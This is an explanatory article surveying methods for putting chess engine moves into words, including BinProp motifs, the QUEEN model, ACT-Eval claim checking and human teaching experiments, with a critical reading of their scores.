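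BinProp raised every model's average. The improvement for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.004 to a gain of 0.088. Fable 5 rose from last place when asked directly to first with BinProp.

Outside chess, the method raised the scores of all eight models in Go and shogi, and of every model except Fable 5 in draughts, where Fable 5's score fell from 0.355 to 0.241. Press and Golubev also applied it to the famous and puzzling move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's team had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. BinProp found three motifs that held eight plies after this move but not after three alternatives. The published comparison shows only one continuation for each move, so some of the differences could be accidental.

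### How BinProp finds motifs

BinProp looks for features that usually accompany an advantage, whatever the position. Press and Golubev collected 200,000 positions from online games between strong players. In half of them the player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns, and in the other half that player is behind by the same amount. The language model proposes one motif at a time, and a computer measures

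Δ(f) = (share of winning positions where f is True) − (share of losing positions where f is True).

For instance, the motif "The player to move is ahead in material" is True in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp discards any motif whose Δ is one point or less. One proposed motif, for a move that restores the material balance by a tactic, was True in 4.3% of winning positions and 6.1% of losing ones. BinProp rejected it and showed the model some of the losing positions where it had been True.

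BinProp also discards near-duplicates. If more than 70% of the winning positions where a new motif is True also satisfy an existing one, BinProp keeps only the motif with the larger Δ. For example, one motif described having an extra piece while the opponent has some compensation. BinProp rejected it because the player was also ahead in material in every winning position where it held.

Each model made 100 proposals, and together the eight collections contain 192 motifs. Many match ideas in chess books, such as having two bishops against one, or a rook on an open file. Two from Opus 5 had little overlap with the other leading models' motifs. One is for positions where the opponent's pieces have to defend or block pawns, and the other is for positions with a badly placed knight or bishop. These are strategic ideas that a player could use as intermediate goals.

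### How BinProp chooses a motif for a move

To explain a particular move, BinProp tests its motifs on the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the lower of two shares, the positives where it is True and the negatives where it is False. BinProp ranks motifs by

Δ(f) × fit(f).

This formula strongly favours motifs that are useful in general. In Opus 5's collection, being ahead in material has a Δ of 0.484, and the opponent having a bad knight or bishop has a Δ of 0.080. If the material motif fits only half of the examples, it scores 0.484 × 0.5 = 0.242. The bad-piece motif scores 0.080 × 1 = 0.080 even if it fits all of them, so BinProp lists material first.

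The formula mattered little. Press and Golubev repeated the selection for four models, choosing at random among motifs with a fit of at least half. Qwen3.5 scored 0.177 this way and 0.174 with the formula, and GLM-5.2 scored 0.240 and 0.233. When the researchers ignored fit and used only Δ, the scores fell to 0.016 and 0.012. A motif's general value therefore does little to explain why a particular move is good.

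Feedback during the search may not be essential either. In shorter runs, three of the four strongest models scored higher when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier proposals or their results. Those were single runs, and repeated runs with other models gave mixed results.

BinProp writes the explanation after it has chosen the motif. In a 2022 game between Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, one motif compared the pressure around the two kings. White's bishop on d3 attacked g6 and h7, and the queen on a3 attacked f8, while Black had no such attacks near White's king. A script put these facts into stock sentences, which a language model then smoothed. The score depends only on the function, so a high score doesn't guarantee a clear sentence.

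Some of the functions would be hard to explain in one clear sentence. For example, Fable 5's motif for a "concrete target" can be True because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. In the two collections with the highest scores, 76% of motifs combined at least two chess concepts, compared with 32% in the two with the lowest. So the motifs that did best were often not the easiest for a player to remember.

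### What the scores mean

A function that answered each position by tossing a coin would score about 0.35, which is higher than any model's average, even with BinProp. It would be right on four of the eight positions in each group on average, but the score uses the lowest of its three results, which would average about 2.8 out of 8. A score of 0.296 therefore does not mean that 30% of the explanations are right.

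Real motifs differ from coin tosses because the positions within a group resemble one another. A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" tends to be right for nearly all of a group or almost none of it, and one bad group is enough to bring the motif's score near 0. The averages probably combine many scores near 0 with fewer high ones.

This also makes it harder to tell why complicated motifs score well. It may be because an advantage usually has several causes. But a function with many conditions may also switch between True and False more often across similar positions, which would raise its score by chance.

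Luck is an even bigger problem when Press and Golubev choose the best motif with hindsight. When they use the test answers to choose each model's best motif for each position, the BinProp average rises from 0.235 to 0.356. When they choose the best from all eight models, it reaches 0.660, which they take as a sign that better ranking or stronger motifs could improve the results. But they are choosing from up to 24 motifs, and the best of 24 coin-tossing functions, chosen the same way, would average about 0.60. Scores for directly prompted motifs also rise, from 0.079 to 0.429. Real motifs overlap, so they would benefit less from luck than independent coin tosses would, but 0.660 is still weak evidence that the collections contain a good explanation for most moves.

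Other results suggest that the score does measure something useful. Press and Golubev repeatedly drew sets of ten motifs and turned each set into a simple evaluation, with one weight per motif, fitted to Stockfish's scores for the 200,000 positions. They then tested each evaluation on pairs of continuations, one beginning with Stockfish's best move and the other with a worse move, to see whether it scored the first higher. Evaluations built from sets with higher motif scores did so more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Some correlation was likely, since both measures are higher for motifs that separate good continuations from worse ones, but this result would be hard to explain if the motif scores were mostly noise.

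Fifteen chess masters also compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. Ten of them chose BinProp more often, which could easily happen by chance. Thirteen chose the higher-scoring explanation more often, which is a clearer result. But a player can prefer an explanation without learning anything from it.

### Does this explain the difficulty of quiet moves?

Press and Golubev gave the models positions from the continuations, which Stockfish had already calculated, so the models did not have to work through long or branching lines. They only had to name what the good positions had in common, and they still did badly when asked directly. This suggests that naming the relevant feature is difficult in itself, at least for language models. The test does not show how much length and branching add to the difficulty, because no version of it required the models to find the continuations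 themselves.

The test also can't show whether quiet moves are harder to explain than forcing ones. It requires quiet final positions but allows the move being explained to be forcing, and both moves in the d6 example are captures. Press and Golubev did not report separate scores for forcing and quiet moves. If a short combination wins a pawn and the position then settles down, "ahead in material" may be a good motif for it. A direct comparison would need forcing and quiet moves with similar advantages over their alternatives, tested in the same way.

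Press and Golubev's test also excludes the smallest differences between moves, such as why castling is nine centipawns better than another sound move. It requires a gap of at least 75 centipawns, whereas the gap in Henkes's example was at most nine. Barthelemy says a best move can be hard to find when its lead is below about 100 centipawns, so some of the tested choices may already be difficult for players.

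Yes/no motifs may be too coarse for many strategic differences. GLM-5.2's mobility motif is True if the player has at least five more legal moves than the opponent. If the best move leads to a surplus of twelve and the alternative to a surplus of six, the motif is True for both and can't distinguish them. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) describes how Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation measured such features by degree. For example, it counted the safe squares available to each piece and added the resulting bonus to those for king safety, space and other features. Press and Golubev chose yes/no motifs because they are easier to interpret, but a single such motif can't show that a move gains a little mobility but loses some king safety.

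Explanations that describe what to do also fit the format badly. Press and Golubev adapted the method of Cui and colleagues, which turns a small tree of engine lines into a written plan. Its plans scored 0.024, or 0.028 when the language model also saw the example positions. To score a plan, they had a language model convert its claims into functions. But "if Black attacks the bishop, retreat it to b3" is an instruction, not a feature that a position has or lacks. A low score therefore doesn't show that the plan would be useless to a player.

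They also tested Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, which looks for 21 known concepts inside Leela Chess Zero's network and has a language model write about the five highest-ranked. It scored 0.051. For a knight move to e4 in a 1980 game between Anatoly Karpov and Evgeny Ermenkov, its comment cited the knight's central position. That is true, but a knight can stay on e4 after the advantage has gone. BinProp's explanation, which combined material balance, king safety and White's attacking pressure, scored much higher.

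Finally, a motif can justify a move without being the reason Stockfish chose it. BinProp never examines Stockfish's network.

Examining the network would not easily settle the matter. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson studied the common practice of training a simple program to detect a concept in a network's internal values. They hid concepts, such as one side having a pair of bishops, from versions of Stockfish's network during training and compared how well those versions played. They concluded that detecting a concept in this way is a somewhat unreliable sign that it matters to the network.

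A player who wants to improve may care less about how Stockfish reached its decision than about whether the motif helps cause the advantage or merely accompanies it. The nearby negatives remove some accidental motifs, but Press and Golubev did not change one feature of a position at a time to see whether the advantage disappeared. A player could therefore achieve a high-scoring motif and still have no advantage.

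## Programs that put engine moves into words

A script has to turn Press and Golubev's motifs into sentences before a player can read them. Other programs are designed to write the whole explanation, including the plan behind a move and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Older programs relied on features that programmers defined by hand, and newer ones use language models.

### Comments built from hand-written features

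In *Automated Chess Tutor* (2007), Sadikov, Možina and colleagues wanted to turn an engine into a tutor that comments on moves in terms of goals. They observed that players can understand a line that wins material by force but may have trouble with "the quiet, strategic lines". Earlier annotation programs had not helped much with quiet lines. A computer chess journal held an annual competition for such programs from 1993. The last winner, a 1998 version of Fritz, was good at pointing out traps that the players had avoided. According to Sadikov and colleagues, it still explained only tactical points, and nobody had entered the competition since. That fits Björnsson's view that developers put playing strength first.

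The tutor used the free engine Crafty, whose evaluation was a sum of hand-written features like Shannon's. It compared the position before a move with the last position of the principal variation. If vᵢ is the amount that feature i adds to the score, the tutor calculated

change in feature i = vᵢ(end of line) − vᵢ(start).

The program described each feature that had improved as an aim of the move. If the knights were nearer the centre and the king was safer at the end of the line, it wrote that the move aimed to centralise the knight and improve the king's safety. A second program tidied up the comments. For example, when a bishop was no longer hampered by its own pawns because it had left the board, this program wrote that a bad bishop had been exchanged.

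This method credits the first move with everything that changes along the line, even if a later move was responsible. It can also miss the most instructive feature when the opponent's best play removes it, which is the problem that hid Short's king march. Sadikov and colleagues describe a weak pawn move by White that gives a black knight an excellent square. Later in the line, Black trades the knight for a bishop and damages White's pawns. The tutor would report the lost bishop and the damaged pawns, but a human teacher would probably mention the knight.

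### What makes a bishop bad

Comments like these are only as good as the features they report, and even a familiar feature can be hard to define. A bishop is usually called bad if its own pawns stand on squares of its colour and block it, but programmers have disagreed about the exceptions. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Bad Bishop* page notes that such a bishop is less of a problem in front of its pawns than behind them, so Crafty penalised it only if it had trouble moving forward.

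In *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (2008), Možina, Guid and colleagues, the group behind the tutor, tried to get a better definition of a bad bishop from experts. A woman grandmaster and a FIDE master judged 200 middlegame positions in which Black had one bishop, and called 78 of the bishops bad. A program then learned rules from half of the positions, using Crafty's features, and its rules agreed with the experts on 72% of the other half. Calling every bishop "not bad" would have scored 61%.

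The program next picked out a position that its rules got badly wrong and asked the experts why. They answered that the pawns did not seriously restrict the bishop, so it was not bad. Crafty's mobility count included obstruction by pieces, so the researchers added a count that considered only pawns. The program then found a bishop that was mobile by this count but the experts had called bad. The experts explained that more of Black's pawns stood on the bishop's colour, some of them in the centre, and the researchers added a feature for that too. After eight rounds and five new features, agreement reached 95%.

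One of the experts' reasons, which concerned what a bishop might do later, never became a feature. They said that the bishop, though hemmed in by its own pawns, was not bad, because it and the queen might create serious threats against White's king. Možina and colleagues considered this reason completely relevant but practically impossible to convert, since it would have needed several very sophisticated features. A player can understand the reason from one sentence, but it was hard to define precisely enough for a program to test.

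### Giving each piece a share of the score

A different approach avoids named features and divides the engine's score among the pieces. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removes pieces from the board in many combinations and asks Stockfish to evaluate what remains. He first converts each score of s centipawns into a winning chance for White with a formula from Lichess:

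p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368s)).

A piece's share is the average change in p from adding it to the board, taken over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. Suppose each side has only a king and a rook. With the kings alone, p is 0.5. Adding White's rook first raises p from 0.5 to about 1, and adding it after Black's rook raises p from about 0 to 0.5. The average change is about 0.5, so White's rook has a share of about +0.5, and Black's rook has a share of about −0.5. Adding both shares to the starting value of 0.5 gives 0.5, a level position.

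The results can match what a teacher would point out. In one of Spinnato's positions, a black rook shut in by pawns has a share of 0.32 in Black's favour, while White's freer rook has a share of 0.56 in White's favour. In another, a white pawn on f4 has a share in Black's favour because it blocks squares White needs for checkmate.

A reader can see the trapped rook on the board, but the purpose of a quiet move often depends on a position that hasn't arisen yet. Stockfish calculates ahead when it scores each arrangement, so later moves affect the shares, but the picture doesn't show those moves or where any piece should go. If it showed AlphaZero's queen on h1 with a high value, a player still wouldn't know that White intended to exchange bishops.

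Kings cause a further problem, because no engine can evaluate a board without one. In Spinnato's example, a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move to g1. The method gives the king no share and highlights a black pawn on d3 instead. It would give the king no share in Short's march for the same reason. Spinnato also warns that a share is an average over boards that may never occur, so a player can't use it to predict what would happen if that piece disappeared from the actual position. The calculation takes about five minutes with 14 pieces besides the kings, and many middlegames have more pieces than that.

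### Separate notes on strategy and tactics

Language models can write about plans as easily as about the current position. In *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested whether notes about strategy or tactics help such models choose a move. Their dataset, MATE, contains about a million positions collected from Lichess. Each test question offers two moves, one of which Stockfish scores clearly higher.

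The strategy notes come from rules written with chess experts, including players of world champion level. The rules sort plans into five categories (material, piece activity, pawn structure, space and king safety), and each category has about 20 stock phrases. A tactical note is a short line from Stockfish with a description of the result. Because most of the positions offered no short tactic, many more have a strategy note than a tactical one.

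Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, for each kind of note. They also tested eight commercial models without extra training:

| Notes with each move | Trained model correct | Commercial models correct, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 50% |
| Strategy | 89.7% | 55% |
| Tactics | 94.6% | 59% |
| Both | 95.2% | 60% |

Guessing would score 50%. Tactical notes helped more than strategy notes, and some tactical notes almost reveal the answer. In one published question, the line for the better move ends with the word "Checkmate!". OpenAI's o1-preview still chose the other move. Its reason was that a pawn prevented the mate, but the queen captures that pawn.

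Strategy notes helped the trained model nearly as much as tactical ones. The model had been trained on the same stock phrases hundreds of thousands of times and may simply have learned which of them usually accompany the better move, so this result does not show that a phrase about a plan can replace a line of moves. The commercial models had no such training and gained only about five percentage points. Wang and colleagues also tried questions with three moves, where guessing would score 33%, and the trained models scored 56.1% with strategy notes and 57.2% with tactical ones. No one checked in any of these tests whether a note gave the real reason for the move.

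### QUEEN, a language model that plays like a grandmaster

Weak play limited what these models could explain, since a reason for a bad move is little use. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN. Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton University built it to play well and explain its moves in prose. QUEEN joins the neural network of Leela Chess Zero to a small general-purpose language model. Extra layers between the two let the language model use Leela's internal values for each square as it writes.

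The researchers first trained those layers on questions whose answers a program could check. Some asked what stood on a given square or which captures were possible, and others asked the same about the position after up to eight further moves. QUEEN answered 96% of the hardest kind correctly. It then learned the format of an explanation from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

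After that, QUEEN learned from its own analysis in seven rounds. Each round worked roughly like this:

1. QUEEN suggested three promising moves in a position and wrote an explanation of the position after each one.
2. If Stockfish found a mistake in one of the three explanations, the process started again from that later position.
3. Another language model combined the three explanations into one for the original position, with reasons why one move was best and the others were worse.
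4. The researchers compared the new line with QUEEN's earlier one at the point where they first differed. They discarded the new explanation if its move there was worse, and trained QUEEN on the rest.

This is a version of minimax in prose, because it builds the explanation of a position from explanations of the positions that can follow. Over the seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, estimated from 32 games against eight engines. On the same scale, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, and the median grandmaster has a Lichess rating of 2730 in fast games. QUEEN is still weaker than Leela's network on its own, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words.

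### Good first moves and the lines behind them

The researchers also examined the line that accompanies each explanation. They used 1,000 tactical puzzles, in which one sequence of moves gains an advantage, and 1,000 general positions from human games. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered expected winning chances by at least 10 percentage points.

Every mistake-free line begins with an acceptable move. Dividing the share of mistake-free lines by the share of acceptable first moves therefore shows how often a good first move had a sound line behind it:

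| Model | Positions | Acceptable first move | Mistake-free line | Good first moves with a mistake-free line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | Tactical | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| QUEEN | General | 97.1% | 66.6% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tactical | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 89.0% | 63.0% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tactical | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 86.8% | 61.5% | 71% |

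All three models found acceptable first moves more often in general positions, but their lines then contained mistakes more often. Two explanations for this are simpler than the idea that models understand tactical moves better than quiet ones.

One possible explanation for the gap is the length of the lines. If each move after the first is sound with probability q, the chance that m further moves are all sound is q^m. With the same q in both sets, the gap would disappear if the general lines had about a third more moves after the first for QUEEN, half more for Sol, and two-thirds more for Gemini. The researchers do not report line lengths for the two sets separately, but their sample line for a pawn promotion has three moves after the first, and their sample line for a quiet queen move has six. Two samples are weak evidence, but a difference of that size would more than account for the gap.

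The other explanation is that a player usually has to see the winning line to find the first move of a puzzle. In a general position, several moves may be acceptable, so a model can play one without calculating a correct line. The general set also contains plenty of captures and checks, as ordinary games do, so it is not a set of quiet moves.

Even a line without mistakes may explain a quiet move poorly. By the Lichess formula, a player must lose about 110 centipawns to fall from a 50% to a 40% winning chance. If the researchers used a similar conversion, a line could give away nearly a pawn in a level position without containing a mistake. That is about twelve times the gap between the two moves in Henkes's example.

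### What QUEEN writes about a quiet move

The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for its choice of variations, the same as Sol and close to Gemini's 3.55, but only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for Sol and 3.30 for Gemini. Sol was also rating its own explanations, which may have raised its score. But QUEEN scored below GPT-5.6 Luna too, another OpenAI model, which got 2.94 for concepts and is rated nearly 900 points lower as a player. Playing strength alone evidently doesn't make a model discuss concepts accurately. The researchers think that QUEEN's self-training can't teach it motifs it has never seen and can pass false ones on from round to round.

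QUEEN's explanation of the quiet queen move mentioned above contains such errors. White plays the queen to c2, and the explanation is that this supports the centre and prepares to connect the rooks. Two moves later White pushes a pawn to e4. The plan is sensible and is described in the terms a coach would use. But the explanation also includes the claim that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", although no knight starts there. It mentions that Black has both bishops but not that White does too.

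QUEEN's case against pushing the pawn to e4 at once has a less obvious gap. It rejects the push because, after a pawn exchange, Black's knight can jump to g4 and attack a bishop. But in the recommended line, White makes the same push two moves later, the same exchange follows, and the knight can still go to g4. QUEEN doesn't explain why the jump is no longer a problem, so the reader has a plan but no reason to play the queen move first.

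The prose also may not reflect how QUEEN chose the move. A model could copy Leela's preferred move and make up reasons for it. To check for this, the researchers took 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's in 538. So QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela, but it could still be choosing moves for reasons that its prose leaves out.

A variant of QUEEN trains on explanations made from engine search and stock phrases. For each move, a program calculates which features of Stockfish's old evaluation changed most and describes up to three of them, much as the tutor built on Crafty did. It calls one line better than another only after covering every reply in its small search tree that could overturn the comparison. This is not a proof, because the tree leaves out other replies. After three rounds of self-training, the variant reached 2497 and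 the main version 2346. Strong play therefore did not require examples from a large language model, though the researchers do not report a concept score for the variant.

### Which claims a program can check

Anyone can spot the false statement about the knight on f8 by looking at the board. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) describes ACT-Eval, a system that automates such checks. It splits a comment into individual claims, and a language model then tests each one with more than 15 chess tools, including Stockfish. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues used it on comments about 325 moves.

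When the models had no chess tools of their own, 10% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's checkable claims were wrong, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.7, 22% for GPT-5.4 and 56% for the small model Qwen3-8B. The two Qwen models often misplaced pieces or proposed illegal moves. The leading models mostly avoided those errors but lost track of the position several moves into a line. Access to chess tools while writing cut GPT-5.4's error rate to 9% and Opus 4.7's to 13%. Most of the remaining errors were tactical. The models misjudged whether an idea worked, overlooked a defence or described a line as forced when it wasn't.

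These figures say much less about strategy, because ACT-Eval tests different kinds of claims in different ways:

| Kind of claim | How ACT-Eval tests it | What passing the test establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "The bishop pins the knight" | Looks at the board | The pin exists |
| "This move wins a rook" | Has Stockfish evaluate the line and its alternatives | Stockfish agrees |
| "White plans to push the pawn to e4" | Checks that the push is possible | The push is legal |
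| "White's pieces work better together" | Leaves it out of the error rate | Nothing |

A claim about a plan therefore has to pass a much weaker test than a claim about a pin. "The queen move prepares e4" would pass for nearly any queen move after which White could still push the pawn. A stricter test would check whether the plan improves White's results and whether the move helps carry it out. Sadler's method of playing many engine games from a position comes closer to this stricter test, but it takes far longer than checking for a pin.

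The error rates are probably too low, even for factual claims. Four strong players reviewed a sample of 50 claims. They agreed with 83–94% of the judgements that a claim was wrong, but with only 14–57% of the judgements that a claim was right. The second range comes from just 15 claims, and the players' "mostly correct" answers counted as disagreement.

A language model without chess tools judges comments less reliably. Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, which Press and Golubev tested, came with a scoring method called GCC-Eval, in which a language model rates a comment using the engine's analysis and a human comment for reference. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues ran GCC-Eval on 451 comments in which ACT-Eval had found at least half of the checkable claims false. A third of them received at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. Among those written by GPT-5.4 without tools, 96.9% did, the same share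 as for all its comments. GCC-Eval rated fluent models above clumsy ones without separating GPT-5.4's mostly false comments from the rest.

### True comments that miss the point

A comment can also be accurate but leave out the reason for the move. In one of the ACT-Eval positions, Black gives check with the queen on h4. White's king has to go to g1, and Black then sacrifices a rook with check, which opens a diagonal to White's unprotected queen. One comment explained this sequence. Another described the pressure on White's king and possible mating threats. Its claims were defensible and its verdict on the move was right, but it didn't mention the rook sacrifice. Because the line was short and forced, a player would have learned more from the engine's moves than from the second comment.

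Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues measured such omissions by listing the ideas in expert comments on 125 moves, from a classic textbook and from a study of elite games played in 2026, and checking how many of them each model covered. Opus 4.7 with tools covered the most, 58.3%, compared with 45.3% without tools. Tools raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's coverage from 30.1% to 53.2%. They did not improve GPT-5.4's coverage (44.6% without, 44.0% with), although they made it almost perfect at telling bad moves from good ones. So a model that has Stockfish's verdict and lines can still leave out ideas that an expert would mention.

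The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because two human reviewers credited comments with more of the experts' ideas than ACT-Eval did. A comment also gets no credit for a sound idea that the expert did not mention. When Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues took the best comment on each move from all the models, with and without tools, coverage rose to 83.1%, partly because this allowed up to ten attempts at each move. Most of the experts' ideas therefore appeared in at least one model's comment, but no single model included them reliably.

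## Experiments in teaching engine moves to people

A comment can cover most of an expert's ideas without making the reader better at chess, and the only way to find out whether it helps is to watch people play. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught paid online participants about forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, such as the one AlphaZero's rook created from d1. When participants made a mistake in a practice puzzle, a program recommended the right move. One group got only the recommendation. A second also got an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a real one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

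Everyone then solved puzzles without help, scoring higher for using fewer moves and less time. The group given real reasons averaged 0.129, the group given empty reasons 0.102, and the group given no reasons 0.110. Only the difference between real and empty reasons was statistically significant. In a survey afterwards, the three groups were about equally satisfied, and the group given empty reasons did not rate them significantly lower than the group given real reasons rated theirs. Preferences like those of the masters who compared BinProp's explanations are therefore a poor guide to what people have learned.

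Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, had earlier run a longer experiment with 60 non-expert players. On each of three days, the players tried nine endgames, each winnable in fewer than five moves with perfect play. Three of the four groups got help with the middle three endgames, and the fourth never got any. One group saw only the best move highlighted. Another also saw a reason taken from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, such as mobility or danger to the king. The last group saw the highlighted move, those reasons, and notes about captures, checks and imminent checkmates.

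In the endgames played without help, the fourth group won significantly more often than both the group that never had help and the group that saw only highlighted moves. Highlighting the best move, which is roughly what a beginner gets from an engine without reading the line, made no significant difference by itself. The third and fourth groups did not differ significantly, and each group had only about 15 players, so the results don't establish that tactical reasons teach and positional ones don't. The endgames were also so short that a note about a coming checkmate was probably the most useful thing to know.

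### Turning a tree of moves into text

Cui and colleagues wanted descriptions that still work when the opponent leaves the engine's main line. For each puzzle, they built a small tree from Stockfish's moves, with only the best move at each of the solver's turns and the three best replies at each of the opponent's. This is like a proof tree with most of the opponent's moves cut off. For a puzzle of three plies, the tree has seven moves: the first move, three replies and an answer to each reply. A language model received the position and the tree, and had to describe the strategy briefly enough for another player to follow.

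The test of a description also tries up to three replies by the opponent after the solver's first move and records the solver's answer to each. Suppose Stockfish puts the solver's winning chances after those answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with the main line first. A test on the main line alone would give 0.9, but the wider test gives 0.3. In a longer puzzle, play continues from the reply the solver handled worst. The final score is Stockfish's evaluation at the end, converted to a winning chance with the Lichess formula that Spinnato used.

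This is much harder to pass by luck than a test on one line, but it is still lenient because the three replies may not include the one that would have beaten the solver.

### Thirty students and a children's chess book

Thirty university students took a version of this test on 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, a 2003 book by Chandler. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution beside the board, and ten with a text that OpenAI's language model o3 wrote from the move tree. Cui and colleagues rotated the puzzles so that each appeared in all three conditions.

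The students entered a move for every position in the tree where it was the solver's turn. Scoring stopped at the first move on the selected branch that differed from Stockfish's choice.

| Help | Main line only | Three replies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.015 |
| The book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.042 |
| Text by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.091 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 | – |

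Both kinds of text helped. On the main line, o3's text closed 56% of the gap between unaided play and the best possible score, and the book's solutions closed 45%. Against three replies, o3's text closed 27% of the gap and the book's solutions closed 33%.

The two columns rank the texts differently, but neither ranking is reliable. The students' scores varied by about 0.12 or 0.13 around each average. With 30 students, that makes each average uncertain by about 0.02, so a difference of 0.018 between the two texts could easily be chance. Cui and colleagues report no significance tests for these results. The drops are more suggestive, because when the opponent had more replies, scores fell twice as much with o3's text as with the book's solutions. The small drop without help is less informative, because many students probably missed the first move, which ended the scoring before any reply could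 matter.

This drop is odd, because o3 had seen three replies at every turn and usually wrote about them, whereas the book's solutions are much shorter. One puzzle, in which White captures a knight on d5 with the queen, suggests a reason. If Black's queen takes back, a white knight gives check on c7 and also attacks the queen, so White regains the queen and is a piece ahead. The book's solution covers this reply and names the fork in one sentence. It leaves out Black's other replies, but White can answer those by taking the black queen on d7, which a student may well see without help.

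o3 wrote about two of those other replies as well, and gave White's answer to both. But it called the knight on d5 a pawn. One of the students complained about errors of this kind, which can make a reader doubt the rest of the text or look for the wrong move.

Stronger students also needed the texts less. Without help, students with Chess.com ratings above 1300 averaged 0.553 against three replies. Those rated 800 or below averaged 0.494 even with the book's solution, so a good explanation did not make up for the difference in skill.

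The experiment measured how well the students could follow a solution, including in positions where the opponent did something unexpected, rather than what they learned. Both texts in the d5 example give the first move outright, and the students could read the text throughout. Das and Chernova later tested their players without the text, but nobody did this with the students.

### Names of concepts against lists of moves

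Cui and colleagues ran a larger set of tests with language models as the solvers, on 100 puzzles from Lichess. They tried giving the solver only the names of the concepts in each puzzle, such as "fork", which Lichess users had confirmed by voting. All the scores in this table come from the test with three replies:

| What the solver received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Only the position | 0.622 | 0.195 |
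| Names of concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| o3's text based on the names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| o3's text based on the move tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The move tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best possible | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The names of the concepts did not help o3. A strong solver already looks for forks, so the word "fork" adds little unless it comes with the square. The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with the names and better still with text that o3 wrote from them, partly because o3 had used its own chess knowledge to suggest moves. Some of these moves were illegal. In one puzzle, o3 suggested two captures with the black queen when the only legal capture was with the king.

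Because the tree contains the answers, it raised o3's score almost to the maximum. Turning the tree into prose lowered the score slightly, but when o3 criticised and rewrote its own text up to three times, its score as a solver returned to 0.851. When gpt-oss-120b revised its own texts in the same way, they became longer and often wrong, and o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678.

No student received the concept names alone, so these results don't rule out that naming a concept helps people. Students and o3 also responded differently to the same texts. Against three replies on the book's puzzles, o3 scored 0.619 with its own text and 0.588 with the book's solutions, while students scored higher with the book's solutions. A description that helps a language model may not help a person, so testing descriptions on models is a poor substitute for testing them on people.

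A solver also needs some skill to use an explanation. Cui and colleagues repeated part of the test in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly. Even when given the full tree, which contained the right moves, o3 did not reliably play them, and it scored only 0.453 when 0.651 was possible.

Cui and colleagues chose chess puzzles, all of them tactical, because good and bad moves in a puzzle lead to very different results, which makes the scores easier to interpret. A quiet move with a benefit 20 plies later would be much harder to treat this way, because with three replies at each of the opponent's ten turns, its tree would have the 59,049 lines counted earlier. Even for these puzzles, some trees with six replies per turn were too long for o3 to read.

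The text grows more slowly than the tree of moves it describes. In one three-ply puzzle, going from one reply to five raised the number of moves from three to 11, but the text only doubled in length. This is partly because unimportant narration was cut. But in longer puzzles the models sometimes left out whole branches, and a reader can't tell from the text whether a reply was omitted because it is harmless or because it was overlooked. McCarthy's condensed tree for the king walk was short because one argument covered many replies, whereas a summary can be just as short because it skips them.

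### Finding plans inside AlphaZero

The second experiment started with moves that nobody could yet explain. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They had released an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), about a year and a half before.

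Schut and colleagues looked for each idea by comparing the line AlphaZero chose with one it considered and rejected. For every position in a line, AlphaZero's network produces a long list of internal values, z. The researchers represent a concept as another list, v, with one number for each value in z. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in that position.

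If AlphaZero chose its line in order to achieve something, the concept should be at least as strong there as in the rejected line at every step:

v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t) for t = 1, 2, …, T.

Schut and colleagues call this active planning, giving the example of a line that makes the player's pieces more active. In prophylactic planning, the player chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. The concept is then weaker in the chosen line, so the inequality is reversed. The researchers left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero valued about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

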